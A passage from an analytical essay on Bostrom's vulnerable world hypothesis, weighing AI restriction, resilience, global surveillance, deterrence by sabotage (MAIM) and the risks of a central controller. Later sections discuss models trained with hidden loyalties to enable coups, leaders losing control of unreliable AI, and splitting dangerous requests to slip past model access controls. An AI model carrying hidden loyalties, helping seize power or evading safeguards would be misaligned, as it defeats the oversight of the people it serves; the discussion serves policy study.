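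Export controls face a similar difficulty. American export rules generally don't cover software that is already public, and US courts held in the encryption disputes of the 1990s and afterwards that source code can count as protected speech. That protection may not extend to model weights, which are long lists of numbers that no person can read. Even if a government won that argument in court, it would still have to enforce the rule against copies on private computers in other countries. An agreement between the United States and China to hold back certain models could lengthen the lag much more than either country could alone.

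### The cryptography findings

Developers can also withhold what their models discover. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so users will have to switch to different methods. The companies reported them to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, writes that the companies will not publish how they found the weaknesses.

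The case for secrecy is unusually good here because an attacker could use the methods right away, while defenders need time to replace the affected systems. They can already switch to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards that rest on different mathematics and don't share these weaknesses. Each month of secrecy lets more organisations do so. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

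Other organisations may take much longer to switch. In 2022 the US government set 2035 as its goal for moving federal systems to the new standards. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, responding to the December news, argued for careful disclosure but against slowing research down, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her argument even if they didn't find the same ones. If other developers' models trail these unreleased ones by three to seven months, as they trail the released ones, some developers could make similar discoveries around the time Anthropic and OpenAI finish switching, when most hospitals and town councils would still be exposed.

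Rivals learned from the announcement that there are weaknesses to find, and that these ones aren't in the post-quantum standards. But without it, few organisations would have had a reason to switch quickly. Switching also can't protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded and might decrypt later, so the buffer may have come too late for some secrets.

### Resilience and its limits

If restriction only delays the spread of advanced AI, most of the protection has to come from other measures. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the main policy should be resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harms, including ones nobody has predicted. They point out that a model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, so the best defences are usually outside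 the model, such as in the recipient's email software. They also think non-proliferation makes society more fragile, because everyone comes to depend on a few companies never making a mistake.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a 2024 paper by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, gives a more detailed version of the policy. It traces the chain of events from the harmful use of a model to the first harm and its wider effects, and describes ways to break the chain at each point. Society can avoid the harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. For an attack on a power grid, for example, the threat of prosecution might deter the attacker, better software might keep the attacker out, and spare generators might keep hospitals running if the attack succeeds. Bernardi and colleagues want to keep controls on models, but they expect these controls to become less feasible as the cost of developing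 a given capability falls and more people can develop it.

Resilience has large advantages over a ban. It helps with ordinary problems too, since spare generators are useful after a storm and cleaner air reduces flu. Toner emphasises that cities, companies and hospitals can start without waiting for an international agreement. These defences also don't depend on knowing who the attacker is or which model he used.

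Defences do have to be ready in time. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could work out how to attack the Firefox browser from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Users were exposed because of the delay in delivery, which Mozilla can shorten because it controls how its updates go out. Many operators of old industrial equipment can't update it so easily.

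How much a delay helps depends on how long the defences take to build. Suppose that a capability brings a 2 per cent yearly risk of disaster from the day it spreads until defences are ready, and that restriction delays its spread by six months. If the defences take one year to build, the delay cuts the total risk from 2 to 1 per cent. If they take five years, it cuts the risk only from about 9.5 to 8.6 per cent. A six-month delay therefore helps a lot with software, where a good fix may take weeks, but helps little where the defence means refitting buildings. In the second case, starting earlier or building faster would help much more than another few months of restriction.

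Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about this than Toner, partly because they expect society to adopt AI slowly, over decades. They may be right about hospitals and factories, which have to change their routines and satisfy regulators. But an attacker has no such routines to change, so misuse can start as soon as one capable person downloads a model. Slow adoption by everyone else could make things worse if it means defenders adopt new tools later than attackers do.

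People usually adapt to a danger by learning from a few small disasters. Banks learned to detect fraud this way, and airlines learned to lock cockpit doors. People could not learn this way from a germ that could devastate civilisation after a single release, so protection would depend mainly on defences already in place when the capability spreads. Governments have been slow to pay for these defences. Someone who expects that to continue has good reason to want restriction to last for years, but a ban on a fixed capability would have to cover more every year to keep working.

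## What would central control have to do to work?

To keep a decisive capability out of the wrong hands permanently, a central authority would need preventive policing that works almost every time and global governance that binds even states that would rather break an agreement or never sign one. Bostrom finds both abilities missing from the semi-anarchic default condition. The first half of premise 5, that central control would work, depends on how reliable these abilities would have to be and whether anyone could develop them.

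| Vulnerability | Preventive policing | Global governance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type-1, easy nukes | Essential | Essential if any state fails to police its own people |
| Type-2a, safe first strike | Little help, and might make war worse | Essential |
| Type-2b, worse global warming | Usually unnecessary, since governments can punish polluters later | Essential |
| Type-0, surprising strangelets | Little help | Little help, since the authority could make the same mistake |

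Bostrom keeps both requirements narrow. The police would need to suppress only acts that nearly everyone strongly condemns, such as destroying a city. The authority would need to settle only disputes in which failure would devastate civilisation. In the "safe first strike" scenario, for example, the authority could order all states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and send in inspectors, or it could keep an arsenal of its own in case a state secretly rebuilt one. Even for this narrow purpose, the police would have to watch people doing all sorts of permitted things to be sure that nobody was preparing a forbidden act.

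### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom calls his version of such policing the "High-tech Panopticon", after Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison where a guard could watch any inmate at any time. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software identifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "freedom officer", who can ask the wearer to explain, or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. The software blurs intimate body parts, and the officers are monitored by both software and human supervisors. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately, to remind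 readers of the other ways people could use the system.

Encryption would be no obstacle, since the cameras would see whatever people typed and read on their screens.

Bostrom says that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. That is just about right today, since covering 8.2 billion people would cost about $1.15 trillion and world GDP is roughly $120 trillion at market exchange rates. In 2019, $140 per person would have been about 1.2 per cent of world GDP, so his estimate was slightly too low then, unless he was adjusting for lower prices in poor countries. He adds that the system would probably pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

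The $140 is a supposition about future prices, though, and it has to cover the officers as well as the cameras. If the software sent each person's feed to an officer for five minutes once a month, nearly three million officers would have to be on duty each day, working eight-hour shifts. Doing so once a day would take about 85 million officers, whose wages alone could use up most of the budget. AI prices have been falling so fast that the machines will probably become affordable well before the officers do. The system is therefore cheap only if the software rarely sends feeds to officers.

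Whether surveillance would catch anyone depends on the weapon. Bostrom considers how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether an observer could tell them apart from harmless activity. A man assembling a bomb in his kitchen might be easy to spot, but a biologist making a dangerous germ at work would use the same pipettes and incubators as her colleagues. To detect her, the software would have to interpret the experiment better than most of them could. Bostrom thinks that states could already protect against a considerable part of the range of Type-1 vulnerabilities if they made full use of existing technology, but he gives no figures for how often such a system would be wrong.

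### Eight thousand plotters

If one person in a million would use the weapon, as Bostrom guesses, a world of 8 billion people would have 8,000 such people. Even a system that caught 99 per cent of them would miss 80.

If each of the 80 attackers destroyed one city and killed a million people there, about 80 million would die, roughly as many as in the Second World War. That is about 1 per cent of humanity, far below Bostrom's 15 per cent threshold for devastation, although losing the 80 richest cities might come closer to his economic threshold. In the earlier example, where civilisation falls after losing 200 cities, it would survive if policing caught 98 per cent of attackers, leaving 160, but not if policing caught 97 per cent, leaving 240.

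If one attacker is enough to destroy civilisation, catching 99 per cent of plotters is not enough. The table shows how effective the policing would have to be, assuming the system misses plotters independently of one another.

| Share of plotters caught | Expected number missed | Chance that nobody gets through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 80 | effectively zero |
| 99.9% | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 0.8 | 45% |
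| 99.999% | 0.08 | 92% |

These odds cover only the plotters alive at the start. If 160 new ones appeared every year, enough to replace all 8,000 over fifty years, the system would have to stop 24,000 in a century. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all, it could miss no more than about one in 228,000. Assuming that plotters succeed or fail independently is also generous to the system, because plotters who know that cameras are watching them will look for blind spots, and one who finds a good method may share it.

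The system would also flag innocent people. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of the population, that would be 8 million people, or about a thousand for every plotter it caught. Bostrom thinks that after the ruin of a few great cities, there would probably be strong public support for jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. To meet that ratio, the system could flag no more than about one innocent person in 10,000, a tenth of the rate in this example. Jailing all 8 million would increase the world's prison population, now more than 11 million, by about 70 per cent.

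A person flagged by a system this accurate still has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a plotter. The chance is this low more because plotters are rare than because of any weakness in the technology.

Suppose investigators look into everyone the system flags before anyone is imprisoned. They clear all but one in a thousand of the innocent, and mistakenly clear one plotter in a hundred. The number of innocent people accused falls from 8 million to 8,000, about one per plotter, but the number of plotters at large rises from 80 to 159. Further checks would make the system fairer, but each would also give plotters another chance to be cleared by mistake.

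Bostrom also mentions a milder version in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" have to wear tags. Tags for 8 million people would cost about $1.1 billion a year, which a single rich country could afford. This version would not stop the 80 plotters who never made the list. The list would also grow. If the 0.1 per cent is a yearly rate and the mistakes fall at random, about one person in twenty would come under suspicion at some point in fifty years.

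### The weakest link

The same arithmetic applies to states. Suppose policing is 99.999 per cent effective everywhere except in one country of 8 million people, a thousandth of the world's population, whose government declines to take part because it values privacy. That country would have about eight plotters, all unwatched. If a single attack could destroy civilisation, the chance that nobody gets through would fall from 92 per cent to about 1 in 3,000.

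In practice it could be worse, since plotters from elsewhere would have a reason to move there. Bostrom notes that something similar is already possible in biology, where rules on who may handle dangerous germs differ between countries, so bad actors could "shop around" for lax ones.

Full participation is hard to get even from cooperative governments. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations were 99 per cent likely to take part, and they decided independently, the chance that all would take part is 14 per cent. In practice they wouldn't decide independently, because other governments could offer them money or threaten sanctions. But no amount of pressure would enable a government to watch people in areas that rebels hold, so the authority would need its own police there.

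How much a holdout matters depends on the weapon. With city-destroying bombs, eight extra attackers would devastate eight cities, but civilisation could tolerate a few small holdouts if the other members guarded their borders well. With a contagious germ that can kill billions after one release, borders would give little protection, so central control would have to be close to universal.

### Routes to a global authority

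The authority could be a treaty body, a coalition of willing states or one dominant state.

A treaty has the best claim to legitimacy, but states have to agree to it. They agreed to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer and which Bostrom counts as a real success. The stakes in that case were lower, because industry soon had substitutes and no country's security depended on the chemicals. During the Cold War, the superpowers spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms and lived in fear of annihilation, yet achieved only limited disarmament.

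Nuclear diplomacy has since become harder. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference that year ended without consensus. A treaty between two superpowers is also a poor model now that China is becoming a third.

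In September 2026 the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that these include no enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI development. She compares them to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which aimed to prevent misunderstandings. Such measures are worth having, but they fall far short of an authority that could order either country to stop.

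Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose a more limited goal for a treaty. States would build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere, whether or not they choose to use it yet. The Off Switch would depend heavily on monitoring and controlling specialised chips. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of misuse, war and loss of control over AI under this plan as low, but admit that it would be difficult to implement. A halt might have to last for decades while researchers learned how to make AI safe.

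Better verification could ease the problem that inspection posed in 1946, when it would have exposed Soviet defences. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers mechanisms built into AI hardware that would let states assure one another, for example, that their AI projects won't undermine anyone's nuclear deterrent. If such a mechanism could confirm that a data centre complied with the rules without revealing anything else about it, governments would have less to fear from inspection. They would still have to trust that nobody had tampered with the chips or hidden others.

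A coalition needs fewer signatures, so it could form faster, but it would still have to restrain everyone outside it. If the members control a chokepoint, such as the manufacture of advanced chips, they can refuse to supply outsiders. Otherwise they may have to use force. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in 2023 that parties to an agreement to stop frontier AI should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The attacks on Iran's nuclear sites suggest that this kind of enforcement is uncertain. Perry World House reports that American and Israeli efforts to destroy the sites and make Iran negotiate away its programme had not succeeded by November 2026. Russia and China, unlike Iran, could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

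The remaining route is for one state to become so dominant that it can impose its rules on the rest. Bostrom notes that this may be faster than negotiation, but a state with such an advantage would already amount to a weak or latent form of global governance. The difficulty, then, is gaining that advantage. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945, and it still failed to gain control over any other country's research.

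Barnett and Scher describe a modern version, in which the US government races to build advanced AI and then uses it to control AI development worldwide. The project would have to keep its lead, develop the technology despite possible limits on hardware or software, keep it from terrorists, avoid war, avoid losing control of its own AI, turn its lead into a decisive advantage, and prevent a power grab at home. If each of these seven steps independently had an 80 per cent chance of success, a figure chosen only for illustration, all seven would succeed only 21 per cent of the time. Failure at some of the steps would itself be a catastrophe. Barnett and Scher call the risk of pursuing the project unacceptable.

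Rivals also have a reason to act before such a project succeeds, because afterwards nobody could hold the leading state to a promise to use its power kindly. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, write that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting the leader's work or stealing its models.

### Deterrence by sabotage

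In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) try to turn this motive into a source of stability. Besides a plan for restricting chips and weights, they propose a regime that needs no central authority, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If a state tries to dominate the others through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Since every state expects this, none should try. Hendrycks and his colleagues prefer MAIM to a voluntary moratorium, which nobody could enforce, and to a single national project, which rivals would attack.

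The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder. A state might start by covertly corrupting a rival's training run, then move to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The threat of sabotage is mainly meant to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without people and each generation builds the next. Hendrycks and colleagues also want large data centres in remote places, so that an attack on one wouldn't kill city residents.

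MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the idea against seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds the most trouble with the red line. AI research is becoming automated gradually, so there may be no clear moment when a state crosses the line, and a foreign government would have to detect from outside a change that even the developers find hard to predict. Hendrycks and colleagues say that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI replies that this is circular, because a threat to punish something is weak if nobody can detect it without inspections. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that states will find one another's progress harder to observe than the plan assumes.

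Sabotage may also only delay a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI. Developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. If a project needs two years of work, and an attack every six months sets it back by two months, it still finishes in just under three years. A state that thinks success would bring world dominance might well accept that delay. Political scientists at RAND, an American research institute, argue that giving up a project leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, so the threat gives a determined state little reason to stop.

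Hendrycks and Khoja answer that many of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their plan. They say ambiguous red lines can work, since nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack even though the United States has never said exactly what would provoke retaliation. Most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would be long enough to react. They see the regime as temporary and hope it will hold for "some years", until states can move to a system with proper verification.

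This last reply makes the plan more modest and more plausible, but it also means the plan only postpones the problem of global governance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also expects such a regime to be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms will keep changing what states have to watch. It notes that the regime works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. There is little sign yet that they do. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still lists a national deterrence strategy for AI as a gap in American policy. The strategy it recommends would punish foreign states that steal or sabotage American AI, whereas MAIM relies on each side's projects remaining open to sabotage.

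The regime is also limited to states. It might keep a balance between the United States and China, but a lone attacker has no data centre to threaten, so Hendrycks and colleagues rely on restricting access to stop terrorists. The two aims partly conflict, since, as Barnett and Scher point out, security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough to let rival governments see in and interfere.

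Two other RAND proposals also do without a central authority. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making countries more resilient so that a rival's breakthrough would be less frightening. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Neither proposal would require states to keep threatening each other's data centres, but mutual restraint would still depend on each side being able to tell whether the other was keeping its word.

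### Building the system before the danger appears

The world might never need a Panopticon if it waited for a specific danger to appear before building one. Bostrom argues that waiting is risky because the danger could arrive much faster than the defence. He imagines that a leading laboratory published a paper last week and a blogger is now uploading an explanation of how anyone could use the result for mass destruction. The world might have hours or days to respond, but a worldwide surveillance system would take many years to build. Agreement among states could take decades, and some governments might change their minds before others had decided. Officials might also be unable to explain the urgency without spreading the dangerous idea.

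He therefore suggests building the system in advance and keeping it mostly on standby. He concedes that this would bring some of the harms of intense surveillance from the start. A ready-made system could also tempt anyone who later gains control of it to misuse it, a danger he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". To reduce this danger, he suggests a design in which several independent parties must all approve before the system can operate, and officials see only the information they need. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a panicky and much worse one in a crisis.

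The objection is that central control would impose burdens and risks from the first day but might never prevent a disaster. Suppose there is a 0.2 per cent chance each year that somebody discloses an easy way to cause mass destruction, and that a finished system would prevent the resulting disaster half the time. The system would then reduce the yearly chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points. If it also created a 0.2 per cent yearly chance of lasting tyranny, someone who thought the two outcomes equally bad should oppose building it. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but being indispensable in an emergency would not be enough to justify having the system for the fifty years before one.

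Standby mode also has a practical problem because nobody can know how well an unused system works. To show that it misses fewer than one plotter in 10,000, its operators would need thousands of realistic tests, in many countries and among people trying to deceive it. They would also have to train the software on recordings of ordinary life to keep false alarms down. Making the system more reliable on the first day of a crisis therefore requires using it more beforehand.

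The timing argument is stronger for tools that watch fewer people. An Off Switch for AI would also have to exist before anyone needed it, but it would monitor chips and data centres rather than people's homes. The world also sometimes learns of a danger in advance. Open-weight AI models have recently matched the best closed ones after three to seven months, which gives some warning but far too little time to build a Panopticon.

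### Licences, verified users and monitored suppliers

How much of the danger Bostrom's narrower measures would cover depends on what an attacker needs.

Licensing and background checks can restrict access to a technology while only specialists can use it. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States began to require laboratories that hold dangerous germs to assess employees who would have access to them, and federal agencies also vet those employees. In the earlier example of 180,000 experienced researchers, screening that excluded half of those willing to use the weapon would cut the chance that at least one such person had access from about 16 to 9 per cent. Once amateurs can do the work at home, people can avoid the checks by not applying for a licence. Bostrom also notes that existing checks concentrate on samples of germs, although information and technology are increasingly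 the main concern.

Verified-user access applies the same idea to AI models. A question about which features of a virus human antibodies recognise could come from a vaccine researcher or from someone trying to evade vaccines, and the wording won't show which. An attacker can also split a plainly dangerous request into many innocent-looking ones. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes sorting a model's answers into risk categories and checking who is asking. Everyday answers would need no verification. To get answers about advanced virology or hacking, users would have to prove that they belong to a recognised institution, through an official email address and confirmation from someone authorised to speak for it.

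This would let a model help real researchers more freely while refusing strangers, so it could be safer and more useful than a model that refuses everyone. Wybitul acknowledges that it would raise privacy concerns, shut out some people who have good reasons but no institution, and sometimes block harmless answers. One proposed way of sorting the answers builds the detector into the model itself, but it still needs testing on large models. The scheme also can't stop an insider. If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters, the sender had credentials the scheme would accept. Nor can it cover open-weight models, so if they keep catching up with closed models as quickly as they have recently, it would restrict a given capability for only some months.

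If only a few monitored providers sell something, anyone who needs it has to go through them. Bostrom suggests that only such providers should have DNA synthesis machines. Nearly everyone who wanted to build a virus from its genetic sequence would then have to place an order that someone could check. This would be much tighter than today's mostly voluntary screening, but it would not affect a person who grew a germ from a natural sample, and it would require most countries to stop selling the machines.

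Such measures can work better together than singly. Suppose that an attacker needs access to a laboratory, help from an advanced model and synthetic DNA, and that each control stops 80 per cent of plotters, independently of the others. Of 8,000 plotters, 64 would get past all three, fewer than the 80 who would escape a Panopticon that caught 99 per cent of them. But the controls wouldn't be fully independent, because a trusted scientist could pass every one. If 80 of the plotters were such people, about 143 would get through in total. That might be good enough against a weapon that destroys one city at a time, but it would be hopeless against a germ that needs only one release. The three controls would stop almost nobody from making a bomb out of a battery, a piece of metal and some glass, because an attacker could get those materials without anyone's permission.

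## Would a central controller be safer than many holders?

An authority strong enough to keep a decisive capability from everyone else could itself cause a catastrophe. It might use the capability, or use the police and cameras that enforce the ban to set up a lasting dictatorship. The second half of premise 5 is that this danger, together with the other drawbacks of central control, is smaller than the danger from many holders.

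Suppose a million people hold the capability, and each has a one-in-100-million chance per year of triggering a catastrophe. The yearly risk is 1 per cent. A controller then restricts the capability, but leakage is 20 per cent, so 200,000 people keep it and the yearly risk from them is 0.2 per cent. If the controller has a 0.5 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe by abusing the capability, the total yearly risk is 0.7 per cent. Over a century, the chance of catastrophe is about 63 per cent with the million holders and 50 per cent with the controller.

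The controller is safer in this example, though hardly safe. If R is the yearly risk from the uncontrolled crowd, L is the leakage and A is the controller's yearly risk of abuse, the controller is safer when

A < (1 − L) × R

The table changes one input at a time and shows where the ranking reverses.

| Input | Value in the example | The crowd is safer if it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controller's yearly risk of abuse | 0.5% | above 0.8% |
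| Leakage | 20% | above 50% |
| Holders without control | 1 million | below 625,000 |
| Yearly misuse rate per holder | 1 in 100 million | below 1 in 160 million |
| Danger from leaked holders, compared with the average | the same | more than 2.5 times as high |

If the misuse rate were ten times higher, a central controller would be much safer than many holders, with a yearly risk of 2.5 per cent rather than 10. But the chance of catastrophe within a century under the controller would still be about 92 per cent, nearly all of it because of leakage.

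Central control should also be compared with ordinary restriction. If restriction kept the capability from half of the million and created no serious new danger of abuse, the yearly risk would be 0.5 per cent, lower than the controller's 0.7 per cent. The controller would be safer than this only if its yearly risk of abuse were below 0.3 per cent. However, a world authority might prevent other disasters too, which would strengthen the case for central control. If war between great powers added a further 0.3 per cent yearly risk of devastation and the controller could eliminate it, the yearly risk would be 0.7 per cent under the controller and 1.3 per cent with an uncontrolled crowd.

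### When the damage can't be undone

So far the two catastrophes count as equally bad. But a disaster at Bostrom's threshold would leave 85 per cent of people alive, and they could rebuild. With the numbers above, having many holders is the better choice if abuse by the controller would be more than 1.6 times as bad as devastation caused by the holders.

How bad the abuse would be depends largely on how long it lasts. If we ignore the leaked holders and assume that a controller has a 0.5 per cent chance of turning tyrannical each year, the chance that a tyranny begins within the first century is about 39 per cent, however long tyrannies last. But in the long run, the world would spend about 9 per cent of its time under tyranny if tyrannies last 20 years on average, and 83 per cent if they last 1,000 years.

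We can roughly check the 0.5 per cent against history. Perhaps eight governments in the twentieth century killed or starved to death a million or more of the civilians they ruled. There were about 100 independent states at a typical time, so that is eight cases in 10,000 years of government, or 0.08 per cent a year. The rate is closer to 0.4 per cent when weighted by population, because Stalin's Soviet Union, Nazi Germany, Mao's China and the Khmer Rouge's Cambodia together had about a third of the world's people.

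These rates could be too low for a controller that monitored everyone by camera. They could be too high for an authority that supervised only laboratories and data centres, which would have much less power over daily life than an ordinary government has now.

### Why past tyrannies ended

Foreign armies overthrew two of those regimes, Nazi Germany and the Khmer Rouge. The other two, the Soviet Union and China, became milder after Stalin and Mao died. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in "The Totalitarian Threat" that a world government could avoid both outcomes. The chapter appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom edited with Ćirković.

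In Caplan's view, a totalitarian regime is most vulnerable at succession, when an official who has privately stopped believing in the system can take power, as Mikhail Gorbachev did. Popular revolt was rarely a threat, because jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep a country afraid. Officials lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could cut off contact with those countries, but it would then stagnate, and its rivals might eventually become strong enough to overthrow it.

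A totalitarian world state would not have this dilemma. Its officials would have no better society to compare with their own, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan thinks stagnation might even help, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than "avoid dangerous change". A few totalitarian superpowers, like the three in George Orwell's *1984*, would be nearly as stable, since each would look as miserable as the others.

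He expects better surveillance to matter less than people assume, because it would mostly catch ordinary dissidents. He worries more about brain scans or genetic tests that could keep secret sceptics out of the ruling party, and about drugs that extend life. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, so if medicine had kept them healthy, they might still be in power.

Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and then last for at least 1,000 more. His estimate was 0.1 per cent if the number of countries does not fall, and 25 per cent if it falls to one. These figures imply that he thought the chance of a single world state was at most about one in five. He admitted that his estimates involve a great deal of guesswork.

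Caplan's 25 per cent, often cited as a warning against world government, is a yearly risk of only about 0.03 per cent when spread evenly over 1,000 years. With that figure in place of 0.5, the controller in the opening example would be far safer than the crowd. This comparison isn't quite fair to Caplan, because if the single state existed for only the last of those ten centuries, the same 25 per cent would mean almost 0.3 per cent a year. He also left out tyrannies that last less than 1,000 years, though a state that collapsed after two centuries of terror would still be a catastrophe.

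Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than today's arrangement does. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin as a democracy, but he worried about what it might later become. By then, no free countries would be left to serve as a safety valve, and people would have nowhere to go. Roughly three million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out in *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* that nobody could "vote with their feet" against a world government.

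*Stable totalitarianism*, an online overview of the problem, ranks it somewhat below the most urgent problems because a regime would have to complete several unlikely steps. It would first have to dominate much of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government, and then entrench itself. This is reassuring about the world today, but central control would make the first step much easier because a would-be dictator could take over an authority that already reached everywhere.

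Caplan also sees a danger in the argument for central control itself. Totalitarian movements usually begin by claiming that the world faces a grave danger that only great sacrifices can avert. He concedes that if humanity really were doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil. But he objects that people have made such claims many times, and that few of the dangers turned out to be as intolerable as they seemed.

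### Seizing power with AI

Even a dictator needs soldiers, clerks and engineers, and he can fall if they refuse to cooperate. The August 1991 coup against Gorbachev failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of the people who might refuse.

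Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into models that the government and army later adopt. Or a small group could have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design. They think that leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officers are the most likely to try, and that even established democracies could be at risk.

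If they are right, A may be much higher for a controller that relies on AI than the record of past governments suggests. AI could also solve Caplan's succession problem by enforcing a leader's wishes after his death, even if his human successors lost faith in them. But this depends on AI systems reliably doing what their owner wants, which developers cannot yet guarantee. A dictator who handed his army to an unreliable system might lose control of the army.

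Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. They also want outside auditors to look for hidden loyalties, and more than one group to have access to the strongest systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, list takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the great challenges of the coming years. They recommend spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties within and between countries.

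This advice conflicts with restriction because it adds holders. How much that matters depends on how many it adds. If 50 vetted governments, companies and institutes had access, and each had a one-in-100,000 chance per year of causing a disaster, together they would add 0.05 percentage points to the yearly chance of one. That risk would be small enough to accept in exchange for a real check on the controller. The risk would be much greater if a million people had access to the same systems.

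### How control could add to the danger

Tabarrok argues in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* that a global surveillance state would probably increase the total risk of catastrophe. To prevent disasters far into the future, such a state would have to stay in power, so it would treat dissent as a threat. It would also distrust new wealth, because newly rich groups tend to demand political influence, as merchants and industrialists did in feudal Europe. He expects it to hold back useful inventions, including antidotes, while developing dangerous ones for its own use.

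He also points out that governments don't always solve problems they have the power to solve. Many states subsidise fossil fuels and wasteful farming even though they could stop at any time. A world authority could fail in the same way if the officials or interest groups that ran it gained from a dangerous technology.

That is a good reason to doubt that a controller would use its powers well. His prediction about weapons is less convincing. States today develop new weapons largely because their rivals do, and a world authority would have no foreign rivals, though it would still have to fear rebels. The Taiping Rebellion of 1850 to 1864 killed about 20 million people, possibly more, inside a single empire, so putting the world under one government would not make large wars impossible.

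A controller could also create the people it was meant to stop. Ćirković calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, Ye sees Red Guards beat her father to death, and the authorities brand her a traitor and send her to a labour brigade. Years later, at a secret radio base, she receives a message from another planet warning her not to reply. She replies anyway and invites the planet's inhabitants to invade Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. Heavier surveillance could then produce more people who want to destroy civilisation, which would seem to justify still heavier surveillance.

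In the opening example, repression would cancel the controller's advantage if it made the 200,000 leaked holders more than two and a half times as dangerous. Nobody has measured this effect. The economist Alberto Abadie found in 2006 that the risk of terrorism was highest in countries with intermediate political freedom, and lower in both free countries and harsh dictatorships. This suggests that a free country that tightened control might see more violence at first. But ordinary terrorists mostly want political change, and several of the people who came closest to mass destruction, including the leaders of Aum Shinrikyo, lived in democracies. Repression may add to the residual, but it isn't the only source.

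Ćirković is hopeful about people who turn violent because they hate tyranny. They started from a moral objection that others share, so they may be easier to win back than people who simply enjoy destruction.

### Critics of the framing

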